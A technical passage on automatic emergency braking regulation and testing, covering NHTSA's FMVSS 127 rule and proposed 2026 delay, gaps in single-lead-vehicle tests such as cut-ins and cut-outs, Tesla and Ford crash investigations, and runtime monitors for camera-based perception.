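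Carmakers also asked for repeated trials, such as requiring a vehicle to pass five runs out of seven, because the results vary. The Alliance cited NHTSA research in which the TTC at which three vehicles began to brake varied by at least 0.15 s at speeds between 16 and 40 km/h. At 40 km/h, a car travels 1.7 m in that time. NHTSA answered that manufacturers are responsible for the consistency of their vehicles, as they are under every other standard. A five-out-of-seven rule would also be lenient, because a car that hits the target in one run out of ten would pass 97 percent of the time.

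Toyota and Volkswagen proposed allowing contact at up to 10 km/h. They argued that a no-contact rule would lead to more false braking and that NHTSA already tolerates such impacts, since AEB need not work below 10 km/h. NHTSA called the second argument a false equivalence, because a system that has begun an emergency stop can be expected to finish it. It also estimated that a rear-end collision at a relative speed of 10 mph (16 km/h) carries a 21.9 percent probability of minor injury and 0.7 percent of serious injury. It conceded that data on such low-speed collisions are limited.

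The proposal also could hardly reduce false braking noticeably. A car braking at 8 m/s² slows from 10 km/h to a standstill in half a metre, so allowing contact at 10 km/h would let the system start braking half a metre later, which is less than 0.02 s at 100 km/h. Some cars that narrowly fail would pass.

The high test speeds matter more. Toyota argued that they force AEB to act before it can predict what the driver ahead will do, such as turn off the road. A rough calculation supports this. A driver who swerves with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² moves one car width in 0.85 s, in which a car at 100 km/h covers 24 m. Braking from that speed takes 48 m, so AEB must start braking almost a second before the driver's last chance to steer around the obstacle. At 40 km/h, braking takes less distance than swerving. The two distances are equal at about 49 km/h, not far above the highest speed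 at which the UN regulation requires the car to avoid a collision.

Neither side had figures on how often this would cause false braking. The Alliance submitted a simulation in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction and the car has to respond within 0.35 s, faster than the driver behind it could. The simulation shows that a sudden stop is dangerous for the following car, but it doesn't show that false stops would become more frequent. NHTSA called the concern speculative. It assumed in its own cost-benefit analysis that false braking would be as common under the new standard as in current cars, and it acknowledged that there were too few data to measure the rate.

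That assumption is doubtful for a given detector, since braking earlier means acting on weaker evidence. A better detector could brake earlier without more false alarms, which is what NHTSA expects of well-designed systems. The agency also says it can order recalls for false braking, and that it did not intend its two false-braking tests to be comprehensive. Recalls help drivers once a fault has appeared on the road, but a manufacturer needs evidence before the car goes on sale.

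According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, NHTSA estimated that the rule would cost $354 million a year. Carmakers told Congress that the agency had vastly underestimated the necessary hardware and software changes. But NHTSA put the benefits at 17 to 21 times the cost, so they would still be more than five times the cost if it tripled.

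The estimate of benefits is less certain because NHTSA based it on the best performer in each track scenario, combined with curves that relate impact speed to injury. It therefore describes what would happen if every car did as well on the road as the best performer in each scenario did on the track.

The Alliance challenged the rule in court on January 17, 2025. The National Law Review reports that the case has been on hold since February 2025 while the Department of Transportation reviews the standard.

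### The 2026 proposal

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from September 2030 to September 2032. The change is still only a proposed rule, although the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes it sound final. The public has 60 days from the proposal's publication in the Federal Register to comment, and the current deadlines remain in force unless the agency adopts the change.

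The proposal also clarifies how far test speed may deviate from the target, and it adds a procedure to verify that AEB can detect a malfunction and alert the driver. Carmakers had asked for one in 2024, but NHTSA refused, so they had to work out for themselves how to show that a blocked camera triggers the warning lamp.

NHTSA attributes the delay to technology that "has not progressed as much as expected". It cites preliminary tests of 2025 models for its consumer rating program, in which the systems had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement does not include the number of cars or runs, or the speeds at which the cars failed, so it is impossible to tell whether most 2025 models are far from meeting the standard or narrowly miss it in a few conditions.

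The low-light result probably applies more to pedestrians than to lead vehicles, because FMVSS 127 requires tests in the dark only with pedestrians. The high-speed result is more relevant to approaching the stopped car at 100 km/h. It also weakens NHTSA's argument from two years earlier that progress between model years was evidence the fleet could comply by 2029. One successful car shows that compliance is possible, but not how long other manufacturers will need.

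Land Line's *NHTSA* (2026), an article in a trucking magazine, quotes NHTSA's concern in the notice that, if the deadline is kept, manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles and so could not sell them. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no authority approves each model in advance. A company that is unsure whether its cars would pass every test run therefore bears the legal risk itself.

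Safety groups oppose the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls it unnecessary because the industry had more than five years to prepare and 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB. The group finds it confounding that the same department is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking. The 90 percent figure doesn't show whether carmakers can comply, because it includes systems that could not pass the new tests. But even if the tests are hard, a delay postpones the rule's safety benefits. NHTSA had estimated that the rule, once in full effect, would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, including those of pedestrians.

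The carmakers welcomed the proposal but want changes to the standard as well as more time. Boursorama reports that the Alliance maintains that avoiding contact at up to 100 km/h is unrealistic and that, without substantial changes, the standard will make cars brake unpredictably. NHTSA has asked for comments and performance data on practicability and false braking, so the no-contact requirement may be open to revision. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety urges the agency not to weaken the requirement.

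### How far a pass carries over to the road

A track test covers the whole system from lens to brakes, including effects that a simulator may get wrong, such as how the car's nose dips under hard braking and how long the brakes take to build up pressure. A pass is strong evidence that the car can stop for the target used, in the conditions tested, but weak evidence of how often it would fail, because even five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 45 percent.

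A learned detector may recognize the soft target used in track tests better than it recognizes some real vehicles. International standards specify the target's shape and appearance, and every test program uses much the same one, so a developer can easily collect thousands of images of it. A network trained on these images may detect the target at 150 m but a real van with its tailgate open at only 90 m. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because recordings from the company's own test track can enter the training data with everything else.

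Engineers can check for this by keeping all images of the soft target out of the training data, or by parking various real vehicles on the track and comparing the distance at which the detector first confirms each one. The driver can do the second check without risking a collision by changing lanes early. If the detector confirms the soft target from much farther away than the real vehicles, the team should not use the track results to support its detection-range requirement.

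Manufacturers can tune a system to published test conditions in a similar way. FMVSS 127 makes this harder by letting NHTSA choose any speed within a range, so a manufacturer cannot prepare for a few fixed speeds. But the test road is always dry and straight, and the light is always good. A team could lower the confidence threshold in just those conditions and pass, without improving the car's behavior in a wet bend at dusk. NHTSA accepts that its tests are idealized and that a standard cannot efficiently cover the variability of real traffic. NTSB largely supported the tests when NHTSA first proposed them, but it commented separately on how AEB should perform outside the test conditions.

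Studies of real crashes, which include those conditions, compare how often cars with and without AEB run into the vehicle ahead. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which NHTSA and carmakers pool their data, reported in 2025 that AEB reduced such crashes by 46 percent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 percent in those from 2021 to 2023. IIHS researchers found in 2023 that front crash prevention reduced rear-end crashes with other cars by 53 percent. The reduction was only 38 percent for crashes with medium and heavy trucks and 41 percent for those with motorcycles, a difference that a test using only a soft car would not reveal.

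A reduction of about half is a large benefit, but about half of the crashes that would have happened without AEB still happened with it. Some were probably at speeds or in weather beyond the system's limits, and in others the driver may have switched AEB off or overridden it. The studies count crashes of all severities, most of them at moderate speeds, so the same percentage may not apply to crashes into stopped vehicles on motorways. They also combine systems that use cameras, radar or both. A manufacturer therefore cannot use the average as evidence for its own detector.

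The partnership's crash study ends with model year 2023, so it cannot show whether the 2024 models that did much better in the IIHS track test also have fewer crashes.

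## What a test with one lead vehicle leaves out

In a test with one lead vehicle, the system never has to choose between two vehicles or judge whether a car in the next lane is about to move over. A car can pass every run in simulation and on the track without being tested on either ability.

The same detector error can be harmless in one situation and deadly in another. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) therefore pairs each dangerous driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. For a car waiting to turn left at an intersection, the dangerous sequence is a run of frames in which the detector misses or misplaces the oncoming vehicle. A test with one lead vehicle can reveal only the sequences that are dangerous when following that vehicle.

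### Choosing the wrong vehicle

With one lead vehicle on the road, the system can only pick that vehicle or nothing, even in a bend. A bend tests the choice of target only if there is a second vehicle that the system could pick by mistake.

Over a distance d, a bend of radius R carries the lane sideways from the straight line ahead by about

offset = d² ÷ (2R)

On a gentle motorway bend with a radius of 1,750 m, the lane has curved 7.3 m, or two lane widths, away from straight ahead at the ACC detection range of 160 m. The system therefore has to estimate the curvature precisely. If it treats a bend with a radius of 7.3 km as straight, its predicted path is half a lane off at 160 m. At 70 m, where emergency braking needs its first detection, the error reaches half a lane only if the radius is 1.4 km or less. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial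 Automation Mode* (2026), the report on the two BlueCruise crashes, Ford also considers the system more likely to choose the wrong target at long range.

Selecting the wrong vehicle to follow can look like false braking, as when the system picks a slow truck in the next lane. It can also look like a missed detection, even though the detector found every vehicle. If the system picks a car driving at 100 km/h in the next lane, the controller keeps the ego vehicle at speed, and it hits the stopped vehicle in its own lane. The scenario to add is a bend with a stopped vehicle in the ego lane and a moving one beside it, followed by the same bend with the two swapped. The ego vehicle must brake in the first case but not in the second.

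Partial overlap tests the same judgment more finely. At 62 m, an error of one degree in the ego vehicle's predicted direction shifts its predicted path by 1.1 m, enough for the system to confuse a broken-down car that sticks out half a metre into the path with one that is half a metre clear of it. Engineers should test both positions, because a system tuned only on the first will brake for cars on the hard shoulder.

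### Cut-ins

In a cut-in, a vehicle from the next lane moves into the gap ahead of the ego vehicle. This tests detection at the edges of the image, the rule that assigns a vehicle to a lane, and how quickly the tracker accepts a new target at close range.

A long lens, which helps with distant vehicles, is a disadvantage here. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and an image 2,000 pixels wide, the camera sees half a metre to each side for every metre ahead. If a car in the next lane is 7 m ahead, the image contains only half of its rear. A system that infers distance from the width of its bounding box would estimate that the car is 14 m away.

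The rule for deciding when a car has entered the lane matters as much as the detector. For example, consider an ego vehicle at 100 km/h and a car at 80 km/h that moves into its lane at a sideways speed of 0.9 m/s. The gap is 12 m when the car's wheels touch the line. If the system responds at that point, with a delay of 0.5 s and ACC braking at 3.5 m/s², it uses 7.2 m of the gap to match the car's speed, which leaves about 5 m. If it waits until the middle of the car has crossed the line, it loses a second and the gap shrinks to 6.4 m, even though a log of the detector's output would show a correct box in every frame. ACC can then no longer avoid the collision, and emergency braking avoids it with less than 2 m to spare.

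In cut-in tests, engineers should vary the gap, the speed difference and the sideways speed, and include cars that drift to the line and return to their lane. A system that brakes for every car that drifts toward the line reacts early enough to real cut-ins but brakes far too often. Some cut-ins leave too little room for any system, and the runs with perfect perception will show which ones.

### A lead vehicle that swerves away

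In a cut-out, the lead vehicle changes lanes and reveals a stopped vehicle. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs 48 m to stop when braking at 8 m/s². If the stopped vehicle comes into view at 45 m, no improvement to the detector can prevent a collision. The car would hit it at 26 km/h even if it braked at full force immediately, and at 60 km/h with the 0.5 s delay from the requirements table.

Lower speed can. From 83 km/h, the car stops within 45 m with the same delay. The other remedy is a longer following distance, because the ego vehicle's view opens up at

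distance = following gap + length of the lead vehicle + distance the lead vehicle still has ahead of it

The table gives the results at 100 km/h for a lead vehicle 4.5 m long. The three following gaps are based on the ISO limits for ACC.

| Following gap | Lead vehicle clears the view 18 m before the stopped one | Lead vehicle clears it at the last moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s (22 m) | Hits it at 60 km/h | Hits it at 86 km/h |
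| 1.5 s (42 m) | Stops 2 m short | Hits it at 58 km/h |
| 2.2 s (61 m) | Stops 21 m short | Stops 3 m short |

A designer who wants to cover cut-outs at 100 km/h therefore has to remove the short gap settings at that speed, or accept the collision and document it in the safety case. The 1.5 s gap also leaves no margin for consecutive missed frames, since the car travels 5.6 m during four of them.

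Where a collision is unavoidable, it makes more sense to compare the impact speed with that of the perfect-perception run than to require no contact. The engineers should also check whether the car accelerated when the lead vehicle left the lane. Euro NCAP has added these cut-outs to its assessment of driver assistance, but only up to 90 km/h, and the NTSB notes that the vehicle they reveal is moving.

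The Tesla that hit a fire truck in Culver City in 2018 was in a cut-out that left some chance of avoiding a collision. The crash happened at 8:40 in the morning, in broad daylight according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla car was on Autopilot when it hit a Culver City firetruck* (2019). When the vehicle ahead changed lanes, the Tesla began to speed up from 21 mph (34 km/h) towards its set speed of 80 mph, according to Consumer Reports. The system detected the truck and displayed a warning 0.49 s before impact, when the car was about 7 m away. The Culver City Observer's *NTSB Issues Report on Tesla Crash with Culver City Fire Engine* (2019) reports that automatic emergency braking did not engage.

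At 21 mph, a car with the delay and braking of the running example needs 10 m to stop. Even if the Tesla accelerated briskly, at 3 m/s², it would have covered about 17 m before reaching the 31 mph at which it hit the truck. It therefore probably had room to stop when it began to accelerate, and did not need a longer following distance. MediaPost's *Tesla Was On Autopilot When It Hit Fire Truck* reports that the NTSB gave the driver's lack of response to the truck as the probable cause. The late detection is on record, but it doesn't show whether the camera, the radar or the code that combined their data was late.

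### Crossing, overturned and unfamiliar vehicles

A crossing vehicle appears side-on to the camera, and it may still be outside the ego lane when the ego vehicle has to brake. At 100 km/h, the ego vehicle must start braking at least 62 m away, or 2.2 s before it would reach the crossing point. A truck crossing at 20 km/h covers 12 m in that time, so if it will enter the lane just as the ego vehicle arrives, its front is still 12 m to the side when braking must begin. A system that considers only objects in its own lane will brake too late. Radar adds little, because a vehicle moving straight across the road has almost no speed towards or away from the sensor and so resembles a stationary object.

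In 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot in Delray Beach, Florida, drove at 69 mph (111 km/h) into the side of a semitrailer that was crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB reported on the crash in *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020). According to the agency's account, part of which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the truck driver saw traffic coming but did not yield. The NTSB blamed this and other factors, including the Tesla driver's overreliance on Autopilot. The crash is a good reason to test crossing vehicles, but citing it as a detector failure alone would be wrong.

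Testing with an overturned truck or a trailer carrying a boat shows whether the detector finds vehicles that look unlike its training images. The detector may miss such a vehicle for the whole approach, so waiting for more frames does not help. It may also find the vehicle but get the distance wrong. A system that estimates distance by assuming vehicles are 1.8 m wide would place a 16 m trailer standing across the road 62 m away at only 7 m. It would brake hard and far too early, which would look like a success in a test with no following vehicle.

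The Culver City truck combined several of these features. It stood diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights on, according to NTSB's *Car with automated vehicle controls crashes into fire truck*. Engineers should test flashing lights separately, especially in the dark, where they can overexpose part of the image. A beacon that flashes twice a second and is lit half the time produces five bright frames in a row at 20 frames a second. A detector that fails in those frames exceeds the limit of four consecutive misses on every flash. Engineers can easily test this by repeating an approach with the lights on and off. They should also test a vehicle with no lights, since Ford's owner's manual warns that detection is limited for vehicles without tail lights at night.

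### A car behind

A car that stops well short of an obstacle passes the single-lead-vehicle test however sharply it brakes, but the same braking can lead to a rear-end crash if another car is following.

*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (Ghosh, Pant and colleagues, 2019) designs an emergency-braking controller in a simulation that includes such a follower. A broken-down car and warning cones block two lanes. A neural network draws boxes around the cones, and the size of the boxes gives an estimate of their distance. The controller has two settings, a distance and a speed. While the estimated distance is above the set distance, the controller treats the estimate as unreliable and only slows the car to the set speed. Below the set distance, it brakes just hard enough to stop in time, at a deceleration of v² ÷ (2d), where v is the car's speed and d is the estimated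 distance.

The car behind starts at the same speed. A run counts as safe only if the ego vehicle stays clear of the cones and the car behind stays clear of the ego vehicle. One program proposes settings, and a second searches for unsafe runs. The first then uses those runs to build a better model of the detector's errors and choose new settings.

In the first round, the controller relied on distance estimates below 25 m and slowed the car to 7.0 m/s before it reached that range. The search found runs in which the detector estimated that the cones were within 25 m when they were much farther away. The car slowed abruptly and the vehicle behind hit it. Without that vehicle, those runs would have passed, because the car was still far from the cones. In the next round, only a few runs were unsafe, all with a broken-down car nearly the same color as the cones. The final version relied only on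 estimates below 16.5 m and slowed the car to 7.6 m/s, and the search found no more failures.

When each controller starts to rely on the detector, the first must brake at 1.0 m/s² to stop at the cones, and the final one at 1.75 m/s². The final controller would therefore rank worse in a test with only the cones, because it brakes later and harder. Adding the following car to the test was enough to reverse the ranking, even though the model used to choose the settings did not include that car.

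The speeds were far below those on a motorway, and the following vehicle had information about the cones and braked optimally. A human driver would react later, so abrupt braking is probably more dangerous than it was in the simulation.

Adding a following vehicle to the motorway example lets a team set a limit on how long false braking may last. Suppose a driver 28 m behind reacts in 1 s and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the ego vehicle brakes falsely at 8 m/s² and then holds its reduced speed, the follower hits it if the braking lasts longer than about 2.5 s. If the follower is 14 m behind, the limit is 1.4 s. The false-braking row in the requirements table counts a brief jolt and a full stop alike, so a team could add a separate and much stricter limit for events longer than 1.4 s.

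Adding a scripted vehicle behind the test car takes almost no extra work in simulation, and engineers can do it in every existing run, including those on an empty road. They then need two scores for each run, the smallest gap in front and the smallest gap behind.

### A driver who takes over late

Track tests use either no driver or a robot that brakes on schedule. Real drivers vary much more, so a test with a robot does not show whether the warning comes early enough for them or how the system responds when they do something unexpected.

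A driver can back up ACC only if the warning comes well before automatic emergency braking would have to start. The NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared just after drivers looked back at the road. Drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 s took 2 s on average to respond and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 s took 1.5 s and did not crash. At 100 km/h, a driver who responds in 2 s and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs 104 m to stop. If the warning came 70 m from a stopped vehicle, that driver would have only 14 m left to brake and would hit it at about 84 km/h.

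A driver-monitoring camera may not solve this. The one in the Fords raised an alert after the driver had looked away for 5 s, and a 0.2 s glance at the road reset the timer. A car at 100 km/h covers 139 m in 5 s. In one of the crashes, the driver looked at the navigation screen for most of the last 5 s, and the system rated him as attentive. In the other, the system rated the driver as attentive with high confidence, although its photograph showed her holding what was probably a phone above the steering wheel.

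The test should add scenarios in which a driving robot brakes 2 s after the warning, jerks the wheel slightly, or presses the accelerator as a driver might by mistake. Because drivers can override AEB by steering or accelerating, a startled driver might release the brakes while braking is still needed. Only tests with people in a driving simulator can show how often drivers react in these ways.

### Two crashes in hands-free mode

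The NTSB published its final report on the two BlueCruise crashes in March 2026. Both crashes involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E with one forward camera and several radars, and in both, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact.

| | San Antonio, February 2024 | Philadelphia, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 9:48 p.m., with street lighting | 3:16 a.m., with little light at the spot |
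| Speed | 120 km/h (limit 113) | 117 km/h (limit 72, in roadworks) |
| Vehicle struck | Stationary Honda on a straight road | Stationary Hyundai in a bend, off-center in the lane |
| Camera and radar data | None saved | No threat reported by the camera; combined system reported a stationary vehicle 0.4 s before impact |
| Probable cause | Driver distracted and overreliant on the automation | Driver impaired by alcohol, distracted and overreliant |
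| Contributing factors | System's inability to detect and respond to the Honda; the Honda's position, possibly due to its driver's impairment | Speeding; Ford's poor integration of its speed-limit function |

The San Antonio crash was a single-lead-vehicle scenario, at a higher speed and in worse light than in the usual tests. A car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the Honda, but the NTSB found that this was not a cut-out. That car had changed lanes at least five seconds earlier, and the Ford had a clear view over about 400 m, or 12 s of driving.

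Even a perfect detector would not have made the ACC brake, because above 65 mph (105 km/h) Ford's ACC deliberately ignores any vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. A team that tested only at the running example's speed of 100 km/h would conclude that the ACC stops for stationary vehicles, which is false at 106 km/h. Even below the limit, the ACC may fail to respond while the ego vehicle is making a sudden lane change, which a test with a steady approach also leaves out.

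Emergency braking had no such speed limit, but it required high confidence from the camera and radar together. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to reach it for a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed. In San Antonio, the module that should have saved the sensor data recorded nothing, perhaps because it lost power. Without that data, the NTSB could name the system's failure to detect and respond as a contributing factor but could not determine whether the camera had missed the Honda.

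Two seconds before impact in the Philadelphia crash, the combined system reported a moving vehicle 71 m ahead and 4.65 m to the right, probably a car that had just swerved around the Hyundai. It then reported no vehicle for about a second. At 0.4 s before impact, it reported a stationary vehicle 15 m ahead with a confidence of 0, when emergency braking required 5. The NTSB believes this detection most likely came from the radar alone. The car requested a warning only in the last 0.2 s.

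Even these records do not show what the detector did. The camera system's "no threat" result could mean that the network drew no box or that later code discarded one. The NTSB did not list the sensors among the causes of this crash. It could not determine whether the swerving car had hidden the Hyundai, because the module kept data from only the two seconds before the impact.

The Ford's speed may have mattered more than detection. Two seconds before impact, it was 64 m from the Hyundai. If its system had reacted then, with the delay and braking of the running example, the Ford would still have hit the Hyundai at about 56 km/h. At the posted limit of 72 km/h, it would have needed only 35 m to stop. The NTSB concluded that at the posted limit, the car's warning and braking systems would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

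### What the simple test does well

The Mach-E had done well in rear-end tests by three organizations, none of which tested a stopped vehicle at more than 80 km/h. The same test at 120 km/h and at night would have reproduced the essentials of the San Antonio crash without any other traffic, which suggests that the test's simplicity was not the problem.

A test with one lead vehicle is also much easier to repeat than the scenarios it leaves out. In the cut-in described above, the gap changes by 1.7 m if the other car changes lanes 0.3 s later, so two runs on a track can differ considerably. With one stopped vehicle, only the ego vehicle's behavior varies, and when it fails, the cause must lie in detection, distance, delay or braking. With a second vehicle, the system must also choose which one to target and predict what the other driver will do, and choosing the wrong target can look exactly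 like a missed detection.

Failing the test with one lead vehicle is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the system is safe. If a car hits a single vehicle in plain view, in conditions it is supposed to handle, good results in cut-in tests cannot make up for it, and there is little point in running more complicated tests before fixing the fault.

### An order for adding scenarios

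Salay and colleagues calculate the risk from each scenario as the product of how often it occurs, how often the dangerous sequence of errors occurs in it, and how often a crash follows. Suppose a car meets a cut-in every 100 km and crashes in one of every 10 million cut-ins, which is one crash in a billion kilometres. If it meets a suddenly revealed stopped vehicle only once in a million kilometres but hits it half the time, that is one crash in 2 million kilometres. A team that ranked scenarios by frequency alone would start with the cut-in, even though the stopped vehicle would cause 500 times as many crashes.

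Such rates are rarely known at the start, so the order also has to depend on cost and ease of diagnosis. This order seems reasonable for the motorway example.

| Step | What to add | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Higher speeds and darkness, still with one lead vehicle | Needs no new equipment, and covers San Antonio |
| 2 | A follower in every simulated run | Costs almost nothing and changes which runs count as safe |
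| 3 | Cut-outs that reveal a stopped vehicle | Severe, and may force a change in speed or following distance |
| 4 | A second vehicle in a bend, and partial overlap | Tests the choice of target before other vehicles start changing lanes |
| 5 | Cut-ins, including aborted ones | Frequent, but hard to repeat and to diagnose |
| 6 | Crossing, overturned and unusual vehicles, with and without flashing lights | An open-ended list that needs new images and targets |
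| 7 | Late or startled drivers | Needs human participants and a system that no longer changes |

The team tests cut-outs early because the results can change the design. If it has to lengthen the following distance, it will have to repeat any cut-in tests it has already run, because drivers cut into longer gaps more often.

Each step adds one difficulty, so that a new failure has a likely cause. Real crashes combine several difficulties. The Philadelphia crash involved darkness, excessive speed, a bend, an off-center vehicle and another car swerving out of the way. Once the car passes each of the seven steps separately, engineers can test the 21 possible pairs, starting with those whose two steps it passed by the smallest margins.

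## Adding monitors that do not depend on the detector

A runtime monitor checks the system while the car is driving and can trigger a warning, a correction or a fallback (a safe action such as braking or handing control to the driver). A monitor adds cost and can cause false braking, so a team needs a good reason to add one.

The usual argument for independent monitors is that tests cannot cover every possible image, that a detector can miss a vehicle without any sign of uncertainty, and that a check that uses only the detector's output will miss that vehicle too.

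Random runs can bound the collision rate without covering every image, but only for the conditions the engineers sampled. A monitor is useful in the conditions they left out, such as a kind of glare that none of their recordings contain.

When Miao and colleagues simulated rain and fog, the detector gave a nearby vehicle a lower confidence score, which a designer could use as a warning. In another of their scenes, the detector drew no box around the vehicle, so there was no score to check. People can also cause misses deliberately by altering what the camera sees.

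A check that reads only the detector's output for a single frame necessarily inherits the detector's misses. The detector outputs the same empty list when the road is empty and when it misses a stopped car, so the check must either raise an alarm on every empty road or ignore the stopped car. To tell the two cases apart, a monitor needs information that differs between them, such as earlier frames, the image itself or another sensor.

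| Monitor | What it uses besides the detector's current output | Can it respond to a vehicle the detector never reports? |
|---|---|---|
| TTC or RSS limit, fed by the camera | A rule for safe distances | No |
| Runtime enforcement | A specification for the controller's commands | No |
| Consistency check | Earlier frames and the car's own speed | No |
| Out-of-distribution detector | The image and the training images | Only if the image looks unusual |
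| Separate obstacle channel | Lidar or radar | Yes, within the sensor's limits |
| Perception correction | A record of the detector's past errors | Only by assuming that an empty road may not be empty |

### Distance limits and enforced commands

The simplest monitor compares the estimated gap and closing speed with a limit. It might trigger emergency braking when the TTC falls below 2.5 s, which happens 70 m from a stopped vehicle at 100 km/h. TTC gives no alarm when one car closely follows another at the same speed, so a second limit uses the minimum gap from RSS.

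Such a monitor catches errors in the controller. If an end-to-end network keeps accelerating although a separate output shows a vehicle 50 m ahead, the limit overrides the network. A wrong distance estimate can still make the monitor respond too late. In the earlier example, the RSS minimum distance to a stopped vehicle was 83 m. If that vehicle is a sports car and the system overestimates its distance by 25 percent, the alarm comes at a true distance of 66 m, only 4 m before emergency braking can no longer prevent the collision. TTC is less sensitive to this error because the system overestimates both the gap and the closing speed by 25 percent, so their ratio stays correct.

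The controller that Miao and colleagues tested already used the RSS formula for emergency braking. When the controller used the detector's estimates as input, 45 of the 54 scenarios still ended unsafely. Some of those may have been lane departures, which a rule about following distance does not address.

Runtime enforcement changes a command instead of raising an alarm. The enforcer sits between the controller and the brakes and holds a written specification of what ACC may do. In every cycle, it checks whether the requested acceleration could take the car into a state from which it can no longer satisfy the specification. If so, the enforcer substitutes the closest command that the specification allows. Otherwise, it passes the command on unchanged. For example, if the controller commands gentle acceleration at a gap of 30 m and the specification requires 35 m, the enforcer brakes instead.

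The enforcer has to act before the violation, while a permitted command still exists. In a cut-out that reveals a stopped car too late, no command can prevent the collision. The designer must therefore also specify what the enforcer does when it can no longer satisfy the rule, such as braking as hard as possible.

If the detector misses a vehicle, the enforcer's input shows an open road, so it permits acceleration. A specification can limit the damage by including some memory, such as a rule that the car must not speed up for two seconds after losing a target. Openpilot limits acceleration to about 0.9 m/s² at 100 km/h, so if the road really is clear, the rule leaves the car less than 2 m/s slower than it would otherwise be. The rule would have applied to the Tesla in Culver City. But it only prevents acceleration, so something else must make the car brake.

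### Checks over time

A consistency check compares the detector's output with what is physically possible. It predicts where each tracked vehicle should appear in the next frame and raises an alarm if the vehicle is missing or appears far from that position.

Even a driver who swerves hard needs 0.85 s to move one car width, so a vehicle 40 m ahead that disappears from the detector's output within a tenth of a second cannot have left the lane. The monitor can substitute a predicted vehicle for the missing one. The prediction gets worse with time because the lead vehicle may have begun to brake. Braking at 8 m/s² would put it 4 m closer than predicted after one second and 16 m closer after two, so a conservative monitor moves the predicted vehicle closer by those amounts.

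The ego vehicle's speed provides another check, because a stopped vehicle should approach at exactly that speed. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 100 km/h and the system overestimates every distance by 25 percent, a stopped sports car appears to approach at 125 km/h. The car would then seem to be reversing at 25 km/h, which should raise an alarm. With the more ordinary error of 7 percent, the apparent reversing speed is only 7 km/h. One-pixel errors in the bounding boxes can shift a closing speed measured between 90 m and 62 m by about 5 m/s, or 18 km/h, so the check needs many frames to detect the smaller error.

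The same check does not work for a stationary tall van whose distance the system underestimates by 25 percent, because the van appears to be driving away at a plausible 25 km/h. Underestimating the distance makes the car brake too early, but treating the van as moving may make it brake too late.

If the detector misses the vehicle from the start, there is no track to check. This is the main reason to add monitors that do not depend on the detector's output.

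### Unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution detector looks for images unlike those in the detector's training set. It can work in four steps:

1. A network turns each training image into a short list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists.
2. Engineers take a separate set of ordinary images and measure how far each one lies from its nearest neighbors in the training set.
3. In the moving car, the monitor measures the same distance for the current image and calculates what share of the ordinary images lie at least as far out.
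4. If that share stays very low over several frames, the monitor raises an alarm.

The last step needs several frames because alarms based on single frames would be false too often. If the monitor raised an alarm whenever the share fell below 1 percent, it would do so on 1 percent of ordinary images, which at 20 frames a second is 12 false alarms a minute. Combining frames helps less than it would if the images were independent, because an unusual tunnel entrance looks unusual in every frame.

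This kind of monitor can detect fog, snow, glare or a dirty lens, even if the detector draws no box. It is much worse at detecting a small unfamiliar object. At 160 m, a car is 11 pixels high and about 14 wide, less than 0.01% of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image, so a score for the whole image would hardly change if that car were lying on its side. Scoring smaller regions separately would make the monitor more sensitive, but would also create more chances for false alarms.

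A detector may also work well in light it was never trained on and fail on an ordinary car in daylight, so an alarm for unfamiliar images does not reliably indicate detector errors. Every run in the 2021 YOLOv3 braking study by Cleaveland and colleagues used the same red Prius. An alarm for unfamiliar types of vehicle would have gone off in all 300 runs or in none, so it could not have picked out the 20 that failed.

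Engineers can instead train a monitor on labeled examples to recognize particular problems, such as glare and fog. They must know the problems in advance, and the monitor may miss kinds of glare that are not in its training images. A simpler measure, such as the contrast of lane markings at a known distance, needs no training but covers fewer conditions.

### The US investigation of Tesla's cameras

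Tesla has used a degradation monitor in its cars since mid-2021, when it began removing their radar. The software is meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough. It monitors Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver is supposed to watch the road. The monitoring software is now the subject of a federal investigation.

NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust. It closed the first stage on March 18, 2026 with a two-page summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

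Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which the software did not detect the problem or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these crashes, FSD had also lost track of a lead vehicle or never detected it. A consistency check could help when FSD loses track of a vehicle, but not when it never detects one. The summary does not give the number of crashes of each kind.

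Tesla began developing an update to the software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. There may have been more than nine crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data and labeling prevented it from identifying them consistently.

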